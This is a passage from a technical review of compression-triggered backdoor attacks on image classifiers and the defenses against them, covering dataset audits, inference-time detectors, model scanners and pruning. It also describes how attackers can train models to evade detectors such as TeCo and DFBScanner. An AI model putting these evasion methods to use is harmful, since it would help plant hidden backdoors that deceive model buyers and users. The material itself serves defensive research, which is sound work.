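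The tests on these standard triggers did not include compression. JPEG mostly removes fine detail, so a detector trained to find extra detail might well rate a compressed picture as clean. If a defender added compressed copies to the training set, the detector would probably learn to recognize them, but it would then flag every compressed picture, including unpoisoned ones.

#### Detecting the compression-adapted attack

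The compression-adapted attack is a harder test because clean and poisoned images go through the same codec. Li and colleagues, who designed the attack, trained a simple linear detector on the strengths of the wave patterns in each image and tested it on separate images. Balanced accuracy averages the share of poisoned images and the share of clean images that the detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

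| Detector trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 checkerboard | 2 by 2 checkerboard | 86.9 |
| 8 by 8 checkerboard | 8 by 8 checkerboard | 71.0 |
| 8 by 8 checkerboard | 2 by 2 checkerboard | 60.5 |
| 8 by 8 checkerboard | Reactivated FTrojan | 52.5 |
| Reactivated FTrojan | Reactivated FTrojan | 58.7 |

The first two results assume that the defender already has examples made with the attacker's mask. The detector was only a little better than guessing when the attacker used a different mask, and almost useless against a different attack.

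This detector measured how strong each wave pattern was across the whole picture but ignored where the detail was located, which is what distinguishes a checkerboard from normal compression. A detector that compares neighboring squares might work better. Li and colleagues caution that one linear detector's poor transfer does not show that the attack can evade all frequency detectors.

They also compared images using SRM features, which forensic analysts use to find hidden messages. The distance between poisoned and clean images was 0.314 for the coarse checkerboard and 0.207 for the fine one, where anything up to 5 counts as negligible. The distances for FTrojan (0.995) and WaNet (0.628) were also negligible by that standard, so the comparison is little help in judging which attack is easier to find.

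#### Most flagged images are clean

Poisoned images are rare, so even a fairly accurate detector mostly flags clean ones. Suppose 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, and a detector correctly classifies 71% of the poisoned images and 71% of the clean ones. It flags 355 of the 500 poisoned images, but also 14,355 of the 49,500 clean ones. Only about 2.4% of the 14,710 flagged images are poisoned.

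Deleting all the flagged images would remove 29% of the dataset and leave 145 poisoned images behind. That could be enough for some attacks, since the plain compression attack worked with about 50 images at quality 30. Even with 86.9% accuracy on both clean and poisoned images, only about 6.3% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

Such a detector is more useful for comparing classes than for judging single images. If all 500 poisoned images came from other classes and were labeled "cat", the detector would flag 32.8% of "cat" images and 29% of the images in every other class. Random variation alone would rarely produce a difference that large in a class of 5,500 images. But false-alarm rates could also differ by that much between classes for reasons unrelated to poisoning, such as frogs having more texture than airplanes.

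### What the file can reveal

A defender who has the original files may not need a detector. A JPEG file includes the quantization tables that the encoder used, because the coefficients can't be recovered without them. It often also records the camera or editing program. A script can read these fields across a large dataset and group files with identical tables, without decoding any pixels.

This would expose a careless attacker, such as one who re-saved some of CelebA's photographs with tables that no other file in the dataset has. A more careful attacker can decode the compressed picture and save it as a lossless PNG, which removes the tables but keeps the compression trace in the pixels. CIFAR-10 comes as plain pixel values, so its images have no file headers to compare.

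The defender then has to estimate each step in the tables from the values around which the DCT coefficients cluster. This is harder for small images. A CIFAR-10 image has only 16 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels in each color layer, so the defender has 16 values for estimating each step, compared with 784 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Forensic evidence of double compression, which consists of gaps among those values, is strongest when the attacker and the original source used different settings.

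The compression-adapted attack may leave more obvious evidence in the file for some codecs. The video format behind BPG lets an encoder vary the rounding step within a picture. If the attacker's encoder works this way, the file must contain a map of the steps for the decoder, and a program could recover the checkerboard by reading it. With learned codecs, the uneven encoding leaves no such map, because the decoder is the standard one. For the learned codec ELIC, the files are only about 3% larger than normal, which is probably too small a difference to identify individual images.

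### Does compression history depend on the label?

A compression trigger has to correlate with a label, so a defender can audit the training data by recording each image's compression history and checking whether some histories are more common in one class than in the others. This audit is based on reasoning about how the attack works, and the numbers are calculations, not test results.

The defender first groups images by compression history, using file headers where possible and estimates from the pixels otherwise. The simplest grouping is compressed or uncompressed, but grouping by exact quantization table is better. The defender then counts the images of each class in each group and looks for a class with far more images in one group than chance would explain.

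Suppose the attacker takes compressed images from other CIFAR-10 classes and moves them into the cat class. The table shows the share of compressed images when the rest of the dataset is uncompressed, and when half of it was already compressed:

| Images moved | Rest of dataset | Compressed share of "cat" (%) | Compressed share of other classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Uncompressed | 33.3 | 0 |
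| 50 | Uncompressed | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2,500 | Half compressed | 66.7 | 50 |
| 50 | Half compressed | 50.5 | 50 |

In a dataset with no other compressed images, the audit could find even the small attack if the defender can recognize compression reliably. But if the pixel test wrongly flags 10% of uncompressed images, the 50 poisoned images raise the flagged share of "cat" from 10% to only 10.9%. With ten classes to compare, one could easily show a difference that large by chance.

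Even a perfect test misses the signal when the files have mixed origins. The difference in the last row is half a percentage point, which is smaller than the typical random variation of about 0.7 points in a class of this size. The problem would be worse in real web data, because different classes come from different sources. Cat pictures might mostly come from phones and airplane pictures from photography sites, so the share of compressed images could differ between the two classes by ten points or more without any attack.

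Grouping images more finely can recover some of the signal. If only 1% of a web dataset has the exact quantization tables that the attacker used, 50 more such images would raise their share of the cat class from 1% to nearly 2%. An attacker who uses a popular program's default setting avoids this jump, because many innocent files have the same tables. The defender can also compare classes within a single source, such as one website or contributor, which removes many of the innocent differences.

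The audit identifies a suspicious class but not the individual poisoned images in it. That may be enough, since the defender can drop every image in that class that has the suspicious history, or re-encode the whole dataset to weaken the association.

### Correct labels and shifted labels

Clean-label poisoning removes much of the evidence that feature-based methods rely on. Tran and colleagues expect a strong signal because the backdoor changes an example's label. In a clean-label attack, a compressed image of a cat is still correctly labeled as a cat, so its features may look like those of any other cat image. Retraining without a suspicious cluster doesn't expose the poison either, because the new network would correctly classify most of the compressed cat images as cats.

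*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) shows that spectral signatures can fail badly in this setting. The defense was given the target class, which contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. It was set to flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones. For one pair it found almost half of them. The clean-label compression attack has not been tested this way. Spectral signatures might do somewhat better against it because, unlike the hidden trigger attack, it does not try to match the features of clean images.

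Anti-backdoor learning may also have more trouble with clean-label attacks, because the network does not have to rely on the trace as much early in training, but the evidence is mixed. Li, Koren and colleagues tested one that adds a faint wave pattern, and it was among the three attacks whose loss had not fallen almost to zero after two passes through the training data. The loss for another clean-label attack had fallen almost to zero by then.

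The label audit, by contrast, does not depend on wrong labels. In the clean-label CIFAR-10 test by Yang and colleagues, an audit would show that 10% of the images in the target class were compressed and none in the other classes were. This difference is easy to see if the rest of the dataset is uncompressed.

An audit that compares the share of compressed images across classes misses an attack that shifts every class to the next label. Suppose the attacker compresses 250 images from each CIFAR-10 class and relabels them as the next class. Every class then has 4,750 untouched images and 250 compressed ones, so the compressed share is 5% everywhere. Anti-backdoor learning is also less suited to this attack, because the network has to recognize the object before it can learn the shifted label.

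The wrong labels can still expose a shifted-label attack. A defender could adapt the retraining check of Chen and colleagues by training a network on only the 47,500 uncompressed images, then classifying the 2,500 compressed ones with it. If the network assigned most of them to the class listed just before their label, the attack would be obvious. If half of the clean images were also compressed, the poisoned ones would make up only 9.5% of the compressed group. The defender would then need to compare how often the network disagreed with the labels on compressed images with its normal error rate on uncompressed images held back from training.

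## Can a deployed system recognize a triggered image?

Purification alters every picture, including clean ones, whereas a detector leaves the picture unchanged and gives it a suspicion score. The system then refuses any picture whose score passes a threshold, or sends it to a person. Most detectors change a copy of the picture, or the model, and check how the classifier's answer changes, rather than looking for the trigger itself.

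### Overlaying other pictures

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, blends the incoming picture with several clean pictures, one at a time, and classifies each blend. A truck blended with a frog, a ship and a horse should get varied and uncertain answers. If the truck has a sticker that forces the label "cat", the sticker still shows in every blend and the answer stays "cat". STRIP measures this stability by the average entropy of the answers:

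H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

Here pₙᵢ is the probability the classifier assigns to class i for the nth of N blends. With ten classes, H is 0 if the classifier is always certain and about 3.3 if it spreads its probability evenly. STRIP flags pictures with unusually low entropy. It needs clean pictures and the classifier's probabilities, so a customer who sees only labels can't use it.

Blending destroys most of a compression trace, although a sticker survives it. The DCT of an average is the average of the DCTs. Suppose compression with a step of 16 rounded a coefficient in the triggered picture to 32, and the same coefficient is 21 in an uncompressed overlay. The blend then has 26.5, which is not close to any multiple of 16. The overlay also adds fine detail of the kind that compression had removed. Yang and colleagues explain their results by saying that blending breaks the trigger along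 with the picture's content, so the model behaves like a clean one.

STRIP failed against all three compression attacks. Yang and colleagues found similar entropies for clean and backdoored models on all four of their datasets, and Li and colleagues report the same for the compression-adapted attack. Both compare two models, but a detector has to separate triggered from clean pictures on one model. *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* compares the entropies of triggered and clean pictures. They were very similar on MNIST and CelebA. On the GTSRB traffic signs, triggered pictures had higher entropy, so STRIP would have refused clean signs before triggered ones.

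One possible reason is that a half-strength trace makes the network split its probability between the attacker's label and the labels that fit the visible sign, but Duan and colleagues did not test this. Flagging images with high entropy instead would help on GTSRB but not on the other two datasets, where the entropies of clean and triggered images overlap.

A defender could also try overlaying compressed images. If both images went through the same encoder on the same block grid, coefficients of 32 and 48 would average to 40, which is still a multiple of 8. A model that reacts to JPEG at almost any quality might then keep giving the attacker's label. This reasoning rests only on arithmetic, and the defender would have to guess the codec correctly.

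### Is the spread of the trigger the problem?

Results on other attacks suggest that covering the whole picture is not enough to defeat STRIP. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, compared STRIP with the frequency detector of Zeng and colleagues and with their own method, TeCo. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered picture a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with one of their two networks:

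| Trigger | STRIP | Frequency detector | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.790 | 0.989 | 0.911 |
| Blended second picture | 0.726 | 0.966 | 0.935 |
| Smooth low-frequency pattern | 0.973 | 0.886 | 0.939 |
| Pattern generated for each picture (Input-aware) | 0.283 | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.395 | 0.566 | 0.915 |
| Learned faint noise (LIRA) | 0.555 | 0.912 | 0.953 |
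| Hidden text string (SSBA) | 0.364 | 0.896 | 0.868 |

STRIP did best against the smooth pattern, which covers the entire picture. Blending weakens an added pattern of this kind but doesn't remove it. Warping also covers the entire picture, but it changes how pixels relate to their neighbors, and an overlay disturbs those relationships. Compression is more like warping in this respect. The warping result is below 0.5, so triggered pictures tended to have higher entropy than clean ones, as in the GTSRB test by Duan and colleagues.

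The frequency detector, which looks for added fine detail and never queries the classifier, did little better than guessing on warping.

### Heat maps

Grad-CAM, a method for explaining a network's decision, produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that most support the chosen label. It takes the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on from a late layer and computes

heat map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ),

where the weight wₖ measures how strongly the label's score depends on map k. Computing these weights requires access to the inside of the model. If the network labels a stop sign "speed limit" because of a sticker, the map should be hot over the sticker. Defenses such as SentiNet and Februus use heat maps to find a region of this kind, which the defender can then test or cover.

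Compression leaves no distinct region for a heat map to highlight. Yang and colleagues show heat maps for GTSRB pictures with and without their trigger, and both look like those of a clean model, with the heat in similar places. This evidence is a set of example pictures, not a detection rate, but it fits how the trigger works. If every block contributes a little, no single corner should stand out on the map. By contrast, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used patch triggers and found that the heat moved from the object toward the patch.

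A heat map also shows which part of an image the network relies on, but not which features it uses there. If a network relied on rounding errors on the face of a sign, its heat map would highlight the same area as that of a network that relied on the number.

### Many kinds of damage

TeCo needs only the classifier's predicted labels and no clean images. It uses a standard set of 15 corruptions, including JPEG compression, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. For each corruption, it raises the severity until the predicted label changes and records that level, or 6 if the label never changes. The suspicion score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded levels.

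Liu, Li and colleagues designed TeCo after noticing that the predicted labels of clean images change at similar severities under most corruptions, while triggers are robust to some corruptions and fragile to others. Across five datasets, four network architectures and seven attacks, TeCo averaged an AUROC of 0.943. Its results varied much less across attacks than those of STRIP or the frequency detector.

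Choosing a threshold is harder. With a threshold of 1 for every attack, TeCo's average accuracy was about 79%. If it erred equally often on clean and triggered pictures, it would flag roughly one clean picture in five. TeCo can also need 75 extra queries per picture, although lower maximum corruption severities required fewer queries and worked nearly as well.

None of the seven attacks used compression. When one of TeCo's own corruptions is the trigger, the score could go either way, as these made-up cases show:

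| Picture | Level for JPEG | Level for the other 14 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered; only JPEG preserves the trigger | 6 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Triggered; the trigger survives everything | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Clean; only JPEG changes the label | 1 | 6 | 1.25 |
| Clean; all corruptions do equal damage | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the top row, TeCo works as intended. The triggered picture keeps the attacker's label after more JPEG compression but loses it under blur or noise. If the trigger survives more of the corruptions, the levels become more alike and the score falls.

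The third row is a false alarm. On a model with the JPEG-conditioned backdoor, mild compression changes a clean picture's label to the attacker's, while the other corruptions may not change it. The picture gets the same score as the one in the top row because the standard deviation does not show which corruption stood out or how the label changed. A defender who knows about compression triggers should therefore keep the label for each corrupted copy. If JPEG copies of trucks, frogs and ships are all labeled "cat", the problem is in the model, not the pictures.

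The same reasoning applies to the low-pass attack, whose trigger resembles blur. Several of the 15 corruptions are blurs, so more than one might preserve the trigger, which would further raise a triggered image's score.

None of the 15 corruptions produces the compression-adapted attack's checkerboard, so clean images should get normal scores. The trigger survives mild blur and mild noise, and partly survives coarse JPEG compression. Whether TeCo detects it depends on how far apart the breaking points are at higher severities, which Li and colleagues did not measure.

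#### Training a model to evade TeCo

An attacker who controls training can make this kind of test less effective. Liu, Li and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the model to respond to corruption the same way whether or not the image has the trigger. For the patch attack, this cut TeCo's AUROC from 0.911 to between 0.576 and 0.675, depending on the penalty's weight. But it also cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to between 30% and 74%.

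Adaptation worked better for the hidden-string attack. At the smallest weight, TeCo's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.868 to 0.591 while the ASR stayed at 91.7%, and clean accuracy dropped from 92.7% to 89.8%. The same adaptation failed on GTSRB and CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was still about 0.91. Liu, Li and colleagues suspect that any backdoor makes a model respond unevenly to corruption. An attacker using a compression trigger faces another obstacle. Compressing a clean picture creates a triggered one, so the attacker can't require identical behavior on compressed clean and compressed triggered pictures without giving up the backdoor.

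### Brighter pictures and amplified layers

*SCALE-UP* (2023) also works with labels alone. It multiplies every pixel value by several factors, cuts off values above the maximum, and computes the share of these copies that keep the original label:

SPC(x) = (1/|S|) Σₙ 1[f(clip(n·x)) = f(x)].

SPC stands for scaled prediction consistency, S is the set of scaling factors, and 1[…] is 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. A high value is suspicious because triggers tend to keep their effect as the image gets brighter, while ordinary content washes out. One version of the method needs no clean images, and another uses a few from each class.

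SCALE-UP can destroy a JPEG trace because it caps the multiplied pixel values at 255. Without the cap, much of the trace would survive, since tripling the pixel values turns coefficients that are multiples of 16 into multiples of 48. But at a factor of 3, every value above 85 is capped, which erases both the rounding pattern and the differences in fine detail. SCALE-UP might therefore detect a compression trigger in a dark picture and miss it in a bright one. Brightening does not compress anything, so it should not activate the backdoor in clean pictures.

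Faint triggers in general may be able to escape this test, but the evidence is weak. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), 20 pictures of one class had very similar SPC values before and after the attacker added an invisible trigger. The sample is small, and the attack changes the network's architecture and does not involve compression.

*IBD-PSC* (2024) alters the model rather than the picture. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which bring their inputs to a standard range and then multiply and shift them by learned amounts. IBD-PSC amplifies these learned amounts in some of the layers and classifies the picture again. The classifier's confidence changes much less for triggered pictures than for clean ones. The method includes a procedure for choosing how many layers to amplify, and it was tested against thirteen attacks.

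This design looks more promising for compression triggers than blending or brightening, because the compression trace reaches the network intact. It also can't activate a JPEG backdoor by accident. But it requires the model's parameters, so customers of a remote service can't use it, and it depends on the backdoor producing an unusually strong response. An attack that shifts every class to the next one is less certain to produce one, since the model still has to recognize the object.

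Yang, Duan and Li's main experiments do not include TeCo, SCALE-UP or IBD-PSC, so any claim about how these detectors perform on compression triggers is an inference. Research on the approach has continued in other fields. *STEP* (2026), which presents a detector for backdoored audio classifiers, still describes checking for consistency under altered inputs as a main black-box defense.

### Searching region by region

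Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's TRIM detects a trigger by repainting one region of an image at a time and checking whether the label changes. To save work, it stores the result for each region it tests, along with a list of numbers that a separate network computes from the region. If a new region's numbers closely match a stored list, TRIM reuses the earlier result. After 1,000 images, it repainted only 10.2% of candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 27.7% on ImageNet-10, a ten-class set of larger photographs.

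Detection accuracy for a simple patch was above 82% at poisoning rates from 5% to 20%. For a patch that imitates a physical object, it ranged from about 80% to 94%. In a separate test of harder triggers, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report these rates:

| Trigger | Dataset | False positives (%) | ASR left after repainting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate patches | CIFAR-10 | 5.16 | 3.45 |
| Pieces spread over the picture | CIFAR-10 | 2.92 | 2.03 |
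| Pattern generated for each picture | CIFAR-10 | 5.06 | 16.34 |
| Realistic object that fits the scene | ImageNet-10 | 6.19 | 5.13 |

Even at a false-positive rate of 5%, TRIM would flag about 500 of every 10,000 clean pictures, which is a lot for a busy service. TRIM's speed depends on how it repaints. A diffusion model took 5.87 seconds per repainting, and a classical method that fills a gap from the surrounding pixels took 0.02 seconds.

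TRIM's weakness against traces that cover the whole picture affects detection as well as repair. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that TRIM can miss a trigger when another one in the same picture is strong enough to keep the attacker's label in place, and compression is an extreme case of this. TRIM's memory could make detection even less reliable, because a patch of compressed sky looks almost the same as a patch of uncompressed sky. TRIM may match the compressed patch to a region it has already marked as harmless and skip the check.

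The trigger made of pieces spread over the picture is the closest comparison in the table, but its pieces are still separate marks. Removing a few can weaken the trigger enough to change the label.

### Refusing compressed files

The crudest detector rejects every JPEG or WebP file. This could work in a factory where cameras send uncompressed frames straight to the classifier, because any compressed picture would be out of place there. Even then, checking the file type is not enough, because an attacker can save a compressed picture as a PNG.

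On a website, the rule would reject nearly all legitimate uploads. If 95% of them are JPEG files, which the rule rejects, and one upload in 1,000 is an attack, only about 0.1% of the rejected files are attacks. File type may also fail to separate attacks from legitimate uploads, since the trigger can be a second round of compression, as it was on CelebA.

A backdoor that responds to any JPEG file would not stay hidden on a website where 95% of uploads are JPEG files at the size the network uses. With an attack success rate of 97.5%, about 93% of all uploads would receive the attacker's label, and the operator would notice within minutes.

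The backdoor is harder to notice when a service receives only a few JPEG files. If they make up 3% of uploads and the classifier has ten equally common classes, the target class's share of the predictions rises from 10% to about 12.6%, which an operator could attribute to a change in what users send. Recording the file type with each prediction would make the cause obvious, because nearly all JPEG files would have the same label while the other files had a normal mix. This check takes almost no extra work and doesn't require access to the model.

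This method works only if ordinary users trigger the backdoor. An attacker who expects many JPEG files can require a secret mark as well, use a particular second compression, or choose the checkerboard encoding of Li and colleagues. Ordinary traffic then shows no sign of the backdoor, so the detector has to recognize the few images that the attacker sends.

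## Can a backdoored model be identified or repaired after training?

A buyer of a finished model can't search the training data, but can examine the model before using it. Scanners check the model for signs of a backdoor, while repair methods try to remove one, often without first confirming that it exists. Most of these methods need the model's parameters, and many also need some trusted images.

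### Searching for a small patch

Neural Cleanse, a scanner from 2019, relies on a property of patch triggers. In a clean model, an attacker would have to change many pixels to make every picture count as a cat. In a model with a sticker backdoor, a few pixels are enough. For each class t, Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest patch that sends all the trusted images to that class. A mask m gives each pixel a weight from 0 to 1, and a pattern p supplies the replacement colors:

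x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p.

The search adjusts m and p to minimize

Σᵢ L(f(x′ᵢ), t) + λ‖m‖₁,

where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's weights and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes a large mask.

This gives one mask size s per class. Neural Cleanse then measures how unusual each size is with an anomaly index:

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a class's mask size from the median. Suppose the median mask covers 60 pixels, the MAD is 8 pixels, and the mask for "cat" covers 20. The index for "cat" is 40/11.9, or about 3.4. Neural Cleanse treats an unusually small mask with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

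Yang and colleagues ran this test on models with the plain compression backdoor and on clean models:

| Dataset | Index, clean model | Index, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.19 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| GTSRB | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| CelebA | 1.07 | 1.20 |

Neural Cleanse missed all four backdoors and flagged only a clean model. A different threshold would not have helped much, because any threshold low enough to catch the backdoored MNIST model would still have flagged the clean traffic-sign model. Neural Cleanse also missed the JPEG-conditioned attack in *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, where its anomaly index stayed below 2 for every label on MNIST, GTSRB and CelebA.

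The search fails partly because it penalizes large masks, and compression changes the whole picture. It also applies the same pattern to every picture, but compression changes each picture differently. With a step of 16, JPEG rounds a coefficient of 37 in one picture and 27 in another to 32, subtracting 5 from the first and adding 5 to the second, which no fixed pattern can do. The search could paste a compressed-looking texture over most of the picture, but that mask would probably be no smaller than the masks for the other classes.

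Abbasi and colleagues describe the same limit for trigger reconstruction in general. It works against patches that the attacker reuses but works poorly when the trigger varies with the input.

### Scanning the final layer

Some newer scanners detect backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which reads only the parameters of the network's last layer, so it needs no images and never runs the model.

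The last layer turns a picture's features R(x) into a score for each class i:

score = wᵢ · R(x) + bᵢ.

Here wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant called the bias. Suppose the trigger shifts the features by δ. The attacker's class t then beats another class j if

(w_t − w_j) · R(x) + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0.

The first term comes from the image's ordinary content and usually favors the true class. To outweigh it, training has to align w_t with δ, raise b_t, or do both. These changes can make the target class's parameters differ from those of the other classes. The argument doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, so in principle it also applies to compression triggers.

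DFBScanner computes up to 62 measures of the weights and biases, such as their average, spread and length, and combines them into one score per class. It compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern in clean models and flags the model if they differ too much. The class with the highest score is the suspected target.

Yu, Fang and colleagues tested several scanners on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. The best version of DFBScanner did much better than the others:

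| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged (%) | Clean models flagged (%) | Time per CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 45.33 | 13.81 | 383 seconds |
| FeatureRE | 43.67 | 12.86 | 381 seconds |
| MM-BD | 38.67 | 21.43 | 16 seconds |
| BARBIE | 87.85 | 59.05 | 177 seconds |
| DFBScanner | 97.17 | 0.95 | 0.001 seconds |

FeatureRE reconstructs the trigger's effect on the model's features instead of the trigger's pixels. MM-BD looks for a class whose score can rise unusually far above the others, and is meant for triggers of any kind. BARBIE examines the later layers of the network, but flagged more than half of the clean models. Neural Cleanse's false-alarm rate on traffic signs was 12.82%, so the false alarm that Yang and colleagues saw on a clean traffic-sign model was probably not a fluke.

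The ten main attacks in the benchmark include BppAttack, which reduces the number of colors, and an attack that uses a low-frequency pattern, but none uses compression. The detection rates are averages over attacks, so they don't show how well any scanner handled color quantization alone. Plots of a few models give some idea. In an EfficientNet with the BppAttack backdoor, the target class had the highest average weight and the highest bias. In a PreAct ResNet-18 with the same backdoor, the target class had an unremarkable average weight but an unusually long tail of low weights. The same trigger can evidently affect the weights of different networks differently, which is a reason to combine many measures.

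Yu, Fang and colleagues chose DFBScanner's measures and thresholds using 160 other clean models and 864 other backdoored ones, most of which a typical buyer would not have. When they left out half of the attacks at this stage, the scanner still detected 88.17% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and flagged 3.17% of the clean ones. This makes it more plausible that it would detect a kind of trigger it was not set up for. It also detected all 120 models backdoored to shift every class to the next one.

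The detection rate was only 66% on a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and the false-alarm rate rose to 4.19% on a larger set of 382 clean models. The backdoored models were trained at a 10% poisoning rate, while the plain compression attack can work at 0.1%. A backdoor learned from so few images might change the last layer less, though the model still has to give the attacker's label the highest score.

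An attacker who controls training can avoid the scanner by training a clean model first, freezing its last layer, and then training the backdoor into the earlier layers only. This cut the detection rate to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points and attack success rate (ASR) by 8 to 9 points. The JPEG-conditioned attacker could use this method, but the plain compression attacker could not, because that attacker only supplies data.

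A scan also applies only to the version of the model that the buyer scanned. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) warns that organizations often quantize a model's weights (store them less precisely) before deploying it, while researchers usually evaluate defenses on the original. A backdoor might survive quantization even if a defense does not, so a buyer should test the version that will run.

### Pruning and unlearning

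Fine-pruning, a repair method from 2018, assumes that the neurons behind a backdoor are mostly inactive until a trigger appears. The defender runs clean images through the network and removes the least active neurons in a late layer. The defender then fine-tunes the network by training it a little further on clean images.

Yang and colleagues pruned many neurons from models backdoored with the plain compression attack, but the ASR stayed high on all four datasets. They plot the results by the number of filters removed (a filter is a group of neurons that detects the same pattern across the picture) and give no separate result for fine-tuning afterwards. The compression-adapted attack also survived pruning. Li and colleagues report that its ASR on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB always stayed above the clean accuracy, so pruning damaged the classifier at least as much as the backdoor. On CelebA, the ASR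 fell from 100% but stayed above 60%.

Yang and colleagues think their trigger activates neurons evenly, so backdoor neurons and ordinary ones respond alike. One reason to expect this is that clean images contain plenty of fine detail, so a neuron that measures it is active on them. A backdoor that responds to missing detail can use the same neuron and give the attacker's label when the neuron's output is low. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, so it would keep this one.

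Adversarial neuron pruning (2021) ranks neurons by how sensitive they are to small weight changes, chosen to do the most damage to the network's answers on clean images. The idea is that a backdoored network is already close to giving the attacker's label, so slightly changing the neurons that carry the backdoor makes it give that label to clean images. The method gives each neuron a value between 0 and 1, with low values for the sensitive neurons, and removes every neuron whose value is below a chosen threshold.

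Duan and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.9 on models with the JPEG-conditioned backdoor. Clean accuracy fell faster than the ASR on all three datasets, so they found no setting that removed the backdoor and left a useful classifier. The network may use many of the same neurons to classify clean images and to carry out the backdoor, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

I-BAU (2022) removes no neurons. It alternates between constructing a trigger and training the model to ignore it, which amounts to solving

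min over θ of [ max over small δ of Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ].

In the inner step, the defender looks for one faint pattern δ that causes as many mistakes as possible when added to the trusted images. In the outer step, the defender adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it classifies those altered images correctly. Duan and colleagues note that I-BAU removes many earlier backdoors in a single round. They gave it 100 rounds against their own attack, with these results in percent:

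| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | ASR, before | ASR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 | 98.30 | 99.95 | 83.27 |
| GTSRB | 99.47 | 93.64 | 99.98 | 90.33 |
| CelebA | 78.60 | 72.10 | 100 | 97.50 |

On traffic signs, the repaired model made about twelve times as many mistakes on clean images and still gave the attacker's label to nine in ten triggered images. On CelebA, the repair lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points and the attack success rate by only 2.5. Duan and colleagues used one optimizer and one learning rate, so better settings might improve these figures somewhat.

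I-BAU has the same weakness as Neural Cleanse because both add one fixed pattern at a time to every picture. Training a model to ignore many such patterns doesn't teach it to ignore rounding errors that differ from picture to picture.

### Auditing a model with compressed copies

A buyer who suspects a compression trigger can compress some pictures with ordinary software and see how the model's answers change, without having to reconstruct the trigger. A limited search found no published test of a full audit of this kind, so the procedure below is based on reasoning, supported by measurements from the attack papers.

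The auditor collects 1,000 pictures that have never been through lossy compression, such as raw camera files, with 100 from each of ten classes. The auditor records the model's label for each picture, then makes compressed copies and classifies those too. A sensible set of compression settings would be JPEG at quality 90, 75, 50, 30 and 10, WebP at several settings, and JPEG2000. With twelve settings, the audit takes 13,000 queries, including the originals. It requires only the predicted labels, so a customer of a remote service could run it, as long as the service doesn't re-save uploads before classifying them.

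The auditor should make some copies by compressing the picture at the size the network uses, as the attacker does in training, and others by compressing the full-size picture and then shrinking it, as a phone user would. A backdoor might respond to only one kind of copy.

For every setting, the auditor counts how many pictures the model's prediction changed for, from each class to each other class. The table shows the expected results. The clean model's numbers are invented. The other rows use ASRs from the attack papers, and assume that the model classifies all the originals correctly and that only the backdoor changes its answers.

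| Model and test | Answers that change | Most pictures moving into one class | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, mild JPEG | 40 | 9 | Scattered |
| JPEG-conditioned backdoor, JPEG at quality 90 (ASR 97.5%) | 878 | 878 | Everything moves to one class |
| Plain compression backdoor learned from JPEG, tested with WebP (ASR 41%) | 369 | 369 | Many pictures move to one class |
| Plain compression backdoor with shifted labels, JPEG at quality 75 (ASR 81%) | 810 | 81 | Each class moves to the next |

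In the last row, every class loses 81 pictures and gains 81 others, so the number of "cat" answers stays at 100. The auditor has to record where each picture came from, because someone who only counted labels would see nothing wrong.

Ten pictures would be enough to detect the JPEG-conditioned backdoor, since a clean model would be unlikely to assign nine or ten different objects to the same class after mild compression. The larger sample helps when the auditor's copies only partly match the trigger. If 5% of the pictures outside the target class responded, 45 would move to that class, well above the 9 in the first row.

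Mild compression gives the clearest evidence. At quality 10, even a clean model makes many mistakes, and they may favor one class because the model has trouble distinguishing the damaged pictures. At quality 90, compression should change few of a clean model's answers. A model that assigns most pictures to one class at that setting has a serious fault, whether or not an attacker planted it.

The same audit works for other artifacts that software can reproduce. An auditor could test for BppAttack using copies of images reduced to 32 color levels with dithering, and for the low-pass attack using copies filtered at several cutoffs.

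#### What the audit can miss

A model with the secret-mark version of the JPEG-conditioned backdoor would pass, because the auditor's copies don't have the mark.

The compression-adapted attack would probably pass too, since normal compression doesn't activate its backdoor. An auditor could add copies encoded with the checkerboard and concentric-square masks that Li and colleagues used, but an attacker can choose any other layout. It is unclear how closely a copy would have to match the attacker's mask to activate the backdoor.

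A test that starts from uncompressed pictures can miss a backdoor triggered by a second round of compression, as the one on CelebA was. An auditor should therefore also re-save ordinary JPEG files and compare the classifier's predictions before and after.

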